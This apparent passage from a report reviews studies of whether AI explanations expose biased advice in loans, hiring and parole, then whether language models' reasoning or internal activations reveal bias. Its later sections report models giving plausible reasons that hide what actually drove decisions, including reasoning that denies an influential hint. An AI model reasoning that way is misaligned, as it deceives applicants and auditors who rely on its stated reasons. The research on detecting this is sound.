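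Four groups saw an AI model's prediction of the asking price, and a fifth group had no AI. The researchers varied how strongly the predictions differed by race and whether participants saw SHAP explanations, which coloured each detail of the listing according to its effect on the prediction. Both the more biased model and the explanations increased the racial gap in bids, partly because the advice affected bids to Black and white hosts differently. For example, the more biased model led people to lower their bids to Black hosts more than their bids to white hosts.

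The payment rule may explain part of this. Among otherwise similar listings, Black hosts charged $134.60 on average and white hosts $161.80. For the more biased model, the explanations consistently showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price. A participant could take that as a warning about discrimination or as a reason to bid low on those listings, and the experiment doesn't separate these reactions. When participants later bid without AI, their bids no longer showed a significant racial gap, whichever version they had used.

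### A plausible reason can hide the real one

The rental explanations openly displayed race, whereas those in Kuhl and Bush's *When Bias Backfires* (2025) cited something else. The study's 294 participants played hiring managers and chose one candidate from each pair, based on a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. They made 20 choices alone, 20 with advice, and then 20 more alone.

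The advice came from a simple program, not a trained model. Whenever a man and a woman competed, it favoured the man for some participants and the woman for others. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as that the rejected candidate would have been recommended with a better education score. The program always cited a score on which that candidate was weaker, so the explanation was plausible, but it hid the role of gender.

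When the candidates had comparable qualifications, participants followed the advice 70% of the time. Only 8 of the 294 reported noticing the gender bias. An employee who sees one pair of candidates at a time can find an acceptable reason for each recommendation and never notice that the recommendations keep favouring the same sex.

The advice also affected the final 20 choices. People who had seen no explanations went on to favour the same sex as the program, while those who had seen explanations leaned towards the other. Favouring the other sex is also a bias, so this isn't evidence that explanations made people fair. Conscious correction can't be the main reason for that lean, because so few people noticed anything. The rental study found no lasting effect of either kind, so it is unclear how far these effects extend beyond this task.

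### Professionals who knew the advice might discriminate

Few online participants hire people or lend money for a living, so Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

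A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. Both AI groups saw LIME-based explanations of how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so the generic AI's explanations included gender and nationality. The researchers also told the generic AI's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

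The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This low compliance still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

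Every professional who had AI advice also had explanations, so the experiment can't show what the explanations added. Biased advice still affected their choices even when the explanations listed gender as a reason or a warning mentioned discrimination. Changing the advice made more difference than either of these measures.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants discussed how they made such decisions. They put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, together with continuous monitoring of outcomes. It also suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

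### Choosing not to look

Most of these experiments showed the explanation automatically, whereas office software may require an extra click to see it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, used real $10,000 loans from a private US lender to test whether people would ask for an explanation that might reveal discrimination.

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes a study in which 2,512 participants acted as loan officers. The AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or overrule it and approve both loans. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid.

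More people overruled the AI when the explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports an increase of 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. But people could overrule the AI by approving both loans, without working out whether its forecast was wrong. The result therefore shows that people are more willing to reject a model when they see that it uses race or gender, but not that they can find its mistakes.

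*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. If those who looked reacted like people in general, an optional explanation would produce about 3 extra overrides per 100 officers, compared with 7 if everyone saw it.

Tying participants' bonuses to repayment made them more eager to see the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Laziness could explain why people skip explanations in general, but it doesn't explain this difference. To test whether participants disliked extra information, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the plan registered before the experiment, included a version that replaced borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. Without the demographic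 details, the difference between the two pay schemes almost disappeared. It also shrank when participants expected a purely financial explanation.

Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, in which people avoid information that would make a profitable choice uncomfortable. A bank can prevent this by displaying the explanation automatically, but the Commission's experiment suggests that this may not be enough. Changing the bonus would address the motive more directly, because an officer whose pay depends only on repayment has no financial reason to care about rejected applicants who would have repaid.

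### A direct warning about bias

A system could show people how biased it is, so that they don't have to infer this from a list of reasons. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a chart that did this. A red line showed the size and direction of the AI's overall ethnic bias, and bars showed how much each input contributed to it. Forty-eight people with no special expertise made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with both the advice and the chart. The order varied between participants.

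The researchers report that sex and ethnic bias were both significantly lower with the chart than in unaided decisions. The improvement over AI advice alone was marginal. People's decisions were correct about 60% of the time in all three conditions.

The researchers created the advice and warnings themselves instead of using a working model. They balanced the advice so that it was right equally often for each group and drew the bias figures at random, so a warning of high bias did not indicate whether the advice was wrong. The experiment tests how people react to a warning, not whether a system can detect its own bias or whether people can use an accurate warning to find mistakes.

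Another problem is that participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition: 8 alone, 16 with advice, and 32 with advice and warnings. For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between groups and ignored its direction. This stops opposite biases from cancelling out, but it also stops random gaps from cancelling out, and those tend to be larger when there are fewer decisions. With four men and four women to judge, one extra mistake about either sex creates a gap of 25 percentage points. The last column shows the average gap for someone who has no bias and is right 60% of the time about everybody.

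| Condition | Decisions per person | Ethnic gap in accuracy | Sex gap in accuracy | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| AI advice and bias warning | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

The gaps that Daish and colleagues measured are close to those expected from chance, and both shrink in much the same way as the number of decisions grows. The researchers had concluded from an earlier simulation that the unequal numbers would not matter, but these figures make that hard to accept. The sex gap shrank as much as the ethnic gap, although the warnings concerned only ethnicity. Either general caution or chance could explain this.

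A second favourable result has a similar weakness. The average share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% in unaided decisions to 63% with the chart. But half of the candidates reoffended, and people deciding alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all unaided refusals must have been correct. The 45% average may be lower because it includes participants who refused very few candidates, which is more likely with only 8 decisions.

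Warning people directly is still reasonable, because they couldn't discover a difference between groups from one case. A proper test would need equal numbers of decisions in each condition and warnings that were true. The design would also have to be easier to use. Participants identified the size of the stated bias correctly only 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, and they rated the system with the chart as significantly harder to use.

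### Why explanations helped some loan evaluators

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from professional loan evaluators. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang ran a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had about an applicant and whether the evaluators saw the machine's explanations. Evaluators who had both plenty of information and explanations predicted more accurately and showed less gender bias. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider their judgement and notice patterns they had overlooked.

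*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) used a similar design, giving people limited or rich information and either showing or hiding the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* introduces this as evidence for encouraging loan officers to question AI. But Lu explains in the same article that the experiment also tested explanations, by varying whether evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation.

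Seeing those factors made evaluators' disagreements with the algorithm more accurate, like those of the third officer in the opening table, but not much more frequent. Evaluators did best when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another, for instance when it recommended refusal but highlighted factors that looked favourable. Disagreeing very often made their decisions worse.

Lu describes the result as fairer because evaluators wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. That is a benefit, but it is different from a smaller gap between groups. Only the microloan study reports less gender bias. The two studies share two authors and a similar design, so they provide weaker support than studies by independent teams would.

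The evaluators' extra information probably explains much of their success. Suppose the bank's system refuses a fruit grower a loan, and the explanation lists "no income in nine of the last twelve months" as the main reason. An officer who also has the applicant's bank statements can see a large payment every autumn and recognise the mistake. An officer who sees the explanation but has only the system's inputs has nothing to check it against, and one who has the statements but no explanation may not realise that income was the problem.

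If the system makes this mistake mainly about growers, an officer who can recognise it will mostly overrule advice that is wrong, and most of the corrections will benefit the group with the worst results. This makes decisions more accurate and narrows the gap between groups. The participants who judged professors, defendants or job candidates had little chance to spot such mistakes, because they usually saw much the same facts as the AI, or a reason that looked sensible for each case. Likewise, a loan officer who doesn't know that travelling workers often move to start a new job will accept "moved last year" as a good reason to refuse them a loan.

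People don't always realise that their own knowledge makes an explanation more useful. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants how much they would pay to learn why an AI had rated a loan as high risk. The borrower had not worked for two years. Participants then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent that time studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if it showed that the AI had penalised the employment gap, they would know that the AI had probably misjudged the borrower. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only after someone took them through the reasoning. Staff may therefore need training to combine an explanation with what they already know, even when they have no motive to avoid it.

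None of these experiments gave people accurate figures for how often the advice was wrong about each group, so the experiments can't show whether explanations would help people who already had those figures.

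## Can a language model's reasoning or internal workings reveal its bias?

Most of those explanations came from researchers or separate programs, but a language model can write its own. Many models now reason in words before answering. This *chain of thought* resembles the readable account that a refused applicant wants from the system that judged the case, but under the EU court's ruling on explanations, a bank could rely on it only if the considerations in it are the ones that decided the case.

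A model's reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that language models gave stereotyped answers to questions about people and justified them on other grounds. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a related finding that text hinting at a particular answer could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. It also describes later models whose reasoning sometimes included a claim that there was no hint, even though the hint had changed the answer.

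*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the model's answer. This is reasonable, since an incomplete account can still be true. But if the chain of thought leaves out that an applicant's religion influenced a decision, it is no use to someone checking for that bias.

### Searching for what the reasoning leaves out

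Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for features that change a model's decisions but rarely appear among its reasons. It works like this:

1. Sort the applications into ten clusters and show three from each cluster to a language model, which proposes concepts that might affect a decision, such as religion or writing style. It sees no decisions.
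2. Have a language model write two versions of each application, one with more of the concept and one with less. Another model discards concepts whose versions also differ in other ways.
3. Give both versions to the model under test and record its decisions and reasoning.
4. Look at the pairs in which the decision changed. Drop the concept if the reasoning cites it as a factor in more than 30% of them.
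5. Test whether the changes favour one version more often than chance would explain.

The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores every pair with the same decision twice. If b applications succeed only in the first version and c only in the second, a common form of the test calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A large value means that the changes are too lopsided to be luck. Suppose a bank tests whether mentioning a hobby matters.

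| Applications | Approved only with the hobby | Approved only without it | Gap | χ² | Probability of a result this lopsided by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 3 points | 9.3 | 0.002 |
| 2,500 | 150 | 75 | 3 points | 24.3 | 0.0000008 |

The first result would be convincing if the bank had tested only hobbies. But at the usual threshold of 0.05, about five of every 100 irrelevant concepts would pass by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold by the number of concepts (the Bonferroni correction). With 100 concepts it becomes 0.0005, and only the second result passes.

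Researchers tested seven models on choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans, and admitting students to university. Typical effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Version the model favoured | Difference in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female candidate | 5.1 points |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Speaks Spanish | 4.0 points |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 points |
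| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Good English | 4.8 points |
| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Minority-sounding name | 5.8 points |

In the religion example, the two versions of a loan application differed by one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejected version and as a minor concern in the approved one. Each explanation would look sensible to someone who hadn't seen the other.

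For most applicants, changing the religion did not change the decision, so reasoning that leaves religion out may be accurate in their cases. But nobody can tell from a single application whether changing the religion would have changed the decision.

Many influential concepts did appear in the models' reasoning. In a follow-up test on hiring, better English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, and it was mentioned in the reasoning 79% of the time. In university admissions, roughly 80% of the proposed concepts appeared so often in the reasoning on ordinary applications that the search dropped them without testing their influence. The study therefore can't show what share of all influences goes unmentioned.

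Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions that a feature causes. Whether the shift is unfair depends on the task. An employer may need someone who writes good English, but a lender would find it harder to justify favouring applicants who do.

To check the search, the researchers instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The search found 34 of the secret ones and correctly excluded all the open ones. But it counts a factor as cited even when the reasoning describes it as irrelevant, as Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning sometimes did with demographic details in loan applications. If such a factor still changed the decision, the reasoning would be false, not just incomplete, and the search would miss the bias. A third of the reported effects also have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the overall pattern is more certain than any single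 effect.

Every reported gender effect favoured women, and every reported racial effect favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected an older bias, but they have no direct evidence for this. Their hiring test used only one software job, so the direction of the bias might differ for nurses or builders.

### Do newer models have the same biases?

All seven models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed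 no clear gap by race or sex.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, likewise found little or no bias from names signalling race, ethnicity or caste in four models that screened 210 CVs for 14 kinds of job. However, the models' stated reasons often conflicted with their decisions. Roy and colleagues regard this as a compliance problem wherever the law entitles a candidate to an explanation. Their check compares the reasons with the CV and the employer's rules, so it can detect a false statement about a qualification but not an influence omitted from the reasoning.

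These results are encouraging about names, but they don't show that newer models' reasoning is faithful, because Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word answer and switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models. Their prompts were also short, and a model that passes a short test can still fail a more realistic one.

### How realistic details brought bias back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models real CVs with altered names, told them not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

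Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared even though the instructions against discrimination stayed in place, and they always favoured Black and female candidates. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The researchers wondered whether the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gaps persisted when they removed it.

The effect of each detail was hard to predict. When the prompt included Meta's description and asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason first removed these gaps, but they returned when the researchers added the 10% limit. An employer could therefore test one prompt, find no bias, and introduce some later by adding a sentence about selectivity.

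The researchers searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender as a factor. They also found none when they examined 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs the steps to reach an answer. Screening a CV requires no such steps, and a plausible reason for either decision is easy to find.

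*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling models to ignore race and gender removed only part of their bias. The instructions also moved the models' answers further from those they gave when race and gender were left out of the prompt. With the information still in the prompt, a model has to correct for it by the right amount, and overcorrecting is also a bias.

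Deleting names doesn't remove all the information about race either. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. *Interpretability* researchers study what these numbers represent. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction, a particular combination of the numbers that rises or falls with the concept.

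To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks gave each model short artificial texts about white and Black people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives the direction u. They then found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model processes a CV, the edit changes each list of activations v to

new v = v − (v·u − b)u

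where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. Suppose texts about white people average 3 on this measure and texts about Black people average 1, so the midpoint is 2. A CV at 2.7 and another at 1.2 both move to 2, and everything unrelated to that direction stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer.

The edit requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could test it only on four openly available models. It reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the college was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the directions using artificial texts that weren't about those colleges. This is good evidence that the edit removed more than a reaction to certain names.

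To measure the cost, they gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after the edit.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | −0.10 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | −0.48 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | −1.11 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | −3.71 points |

Moving the component to the midpoint changed the share of candidates accepted in the simple test by at most 1.8 points, but setting it to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

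### Other edits have worked less well

No one appears to have directly replicated this edit on the strongest models of 2026, and tests of related edits are less favourable. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier edit that roughly halved racial bias but worked poorly when the prompt was reworded.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four remedies on ten small models. Two removed a direction from the activations, one changed the model's weights, and one added instructions to the prompt. The researchers measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype, and how often it preferred a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one. They combined the two:

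score = coherence × min(stereotype rate, 100 − stereotype rate) / 50

A model with 90% coherence that chooses the stereotype 60% of the time scores 90 × 40/50 = 72. If an edit lowers the stereotype rate to the ideal 50% but also lowers coherence to 70%, the score falls to 70.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases. Scores for other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of cases, for example when an edit aimed at race worsened the score for religion. Removing a direction from one layer reduced the targeted stereotype in 35% of runs, and removing it from five layers did so in 42.5%. An edit with random effects might do about as well.

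This result means that a developer can't assume an edit will work just because a similar one did. It doesn't refute Karvonen and Marks, because their models were mostly larger, and they edited every layer, used the midpoint, and measured decisions about people instead of preferences between sentences.

An edit can also change a model's output without removing the information behind it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes attempts to switch the gender represented in Llama 2 7B, an old model. Before any edit, a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender from the activations 78.1% of the time. After a common edit that adds a direction to the activations, the model preferred words for the other gender in 92.6% of cases, but the edit left a trace that raised a newly trained classifier's success rate to 99.3%. Karvonen and Marks's edit may behave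 differently because it neutralises gender instead of switching it.

### When decisions are equal but the internals are not

Some researchers use the same techniques to look for bias that ordinary tests miss. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma 3 12B, with each pair differing only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-sounding names and 27.13% of those with Black-sounding names. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the network and almost vanished in the last layer.

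They then added multiples of this difference to the activations, a technique called *steering*. In the middle layers, steering turned nearly all of 32 approvals for white-sounding names into refusals. Steering in the opposite direction rarely turned a refusal into an approval. Llama 3.1 showed no reliable reversals.

The experiment shows that the model's racial information can affect its decisions, but it doesn't show that this happens in ordinary use. The strongest steering added 40 times the average difference between the groups, far more than changing a name would. A model also needs some information about groups to understand the text it reads. The finding is still a good reason to test the model in more situations, because Karvonen and Marks showed that ordinary details can bring out a bias that a simpler test missed.

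Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used gentler steering, kept within the normal range of the model's representations. On a credit task, changing the stated gender moved Llama 3.1 8B's predictions by less than 1 point, while steering gave a sensitivity of 5 points. For Saul 7B, a legal model, changing a defendant's dialect moved the conviction rate by about 2.5 points, while steering gave a sensitivity to race of about 20 points.

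That larger figure depends on how the researchers identified race. They obtained 19.66 points from examples of dialect but 4.62 from texts that people had written about their racial identity. The bias ran the same way in both cases, whereas in the ordinary tests, naming the defendant's race instead of changing the dialect reversed the apparent bias. Still, a regulator who set a limit of, say, 10 points would also have to specify how to find the direction.

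In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for an internal direction that represents expertise in three small models. A person's demographic details could affect the expertise measured along this direction even where the models' outputs showed no difference. Steering the models along the direction changed hiring rates, so it had a causal effect on their outputs.

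Directions like these are hard to put into words. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that people can try to label, and found no feature that represented race. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reduced bias from names by editing individual features, with little loss of performance. But the most influential features responded to formal, academic or technical language, not to ethnic names, so an auditor looking for a feature labelled "race" would have missed them. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely used such tools to study demographic bias systematically.

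### Editing a model does not explain a decision

Suppose an employer edits its model and the gap between groups falls from 11 points to 1. Candidates benefit, but those the model rejected still don't learn why. Telling them that a number in the fortieth layer moved from 2.7 to 2 would be accurate but would not help them understand the decision. The employer would still have to give its reasons, and the edit is no evidence that the model's written reasoning has become more faithful.

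The edit also depends on someone already suspecting a particular bias. Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender, supplied examples of each, and measured the gaps before and after. This method would not have revealed a preference for good English. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't edit its internals, so it would have to rely on the developer to make the edit.

Even a successful edit may leave a disparity between real groups. These experiments compare the same CV under different names. Suppose an employer's model selects for interview all applicants with a certain certificate and no others, and 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have one. Changing the name on a CV would make no difference, so the test would show no bias, but the interview rates would still differ by 20 percentage points. The employer would have to ask whether the job needs the certificate.

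No major explainability law or standard appears to require developers to edit a model's internal representations. Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require providers to take measures against bias in their data, and a developer could also choose to edit the model's representations. Tripathy and Buckmann say that auditors currently test outputs as standard, and want them to test internals as well. Requiring edits now would be premature because their effects vary so much. Paired tests with realistic prompts are easier to justify, because they exposed the hiring bias and an auditor can run them without access to the model's internals.
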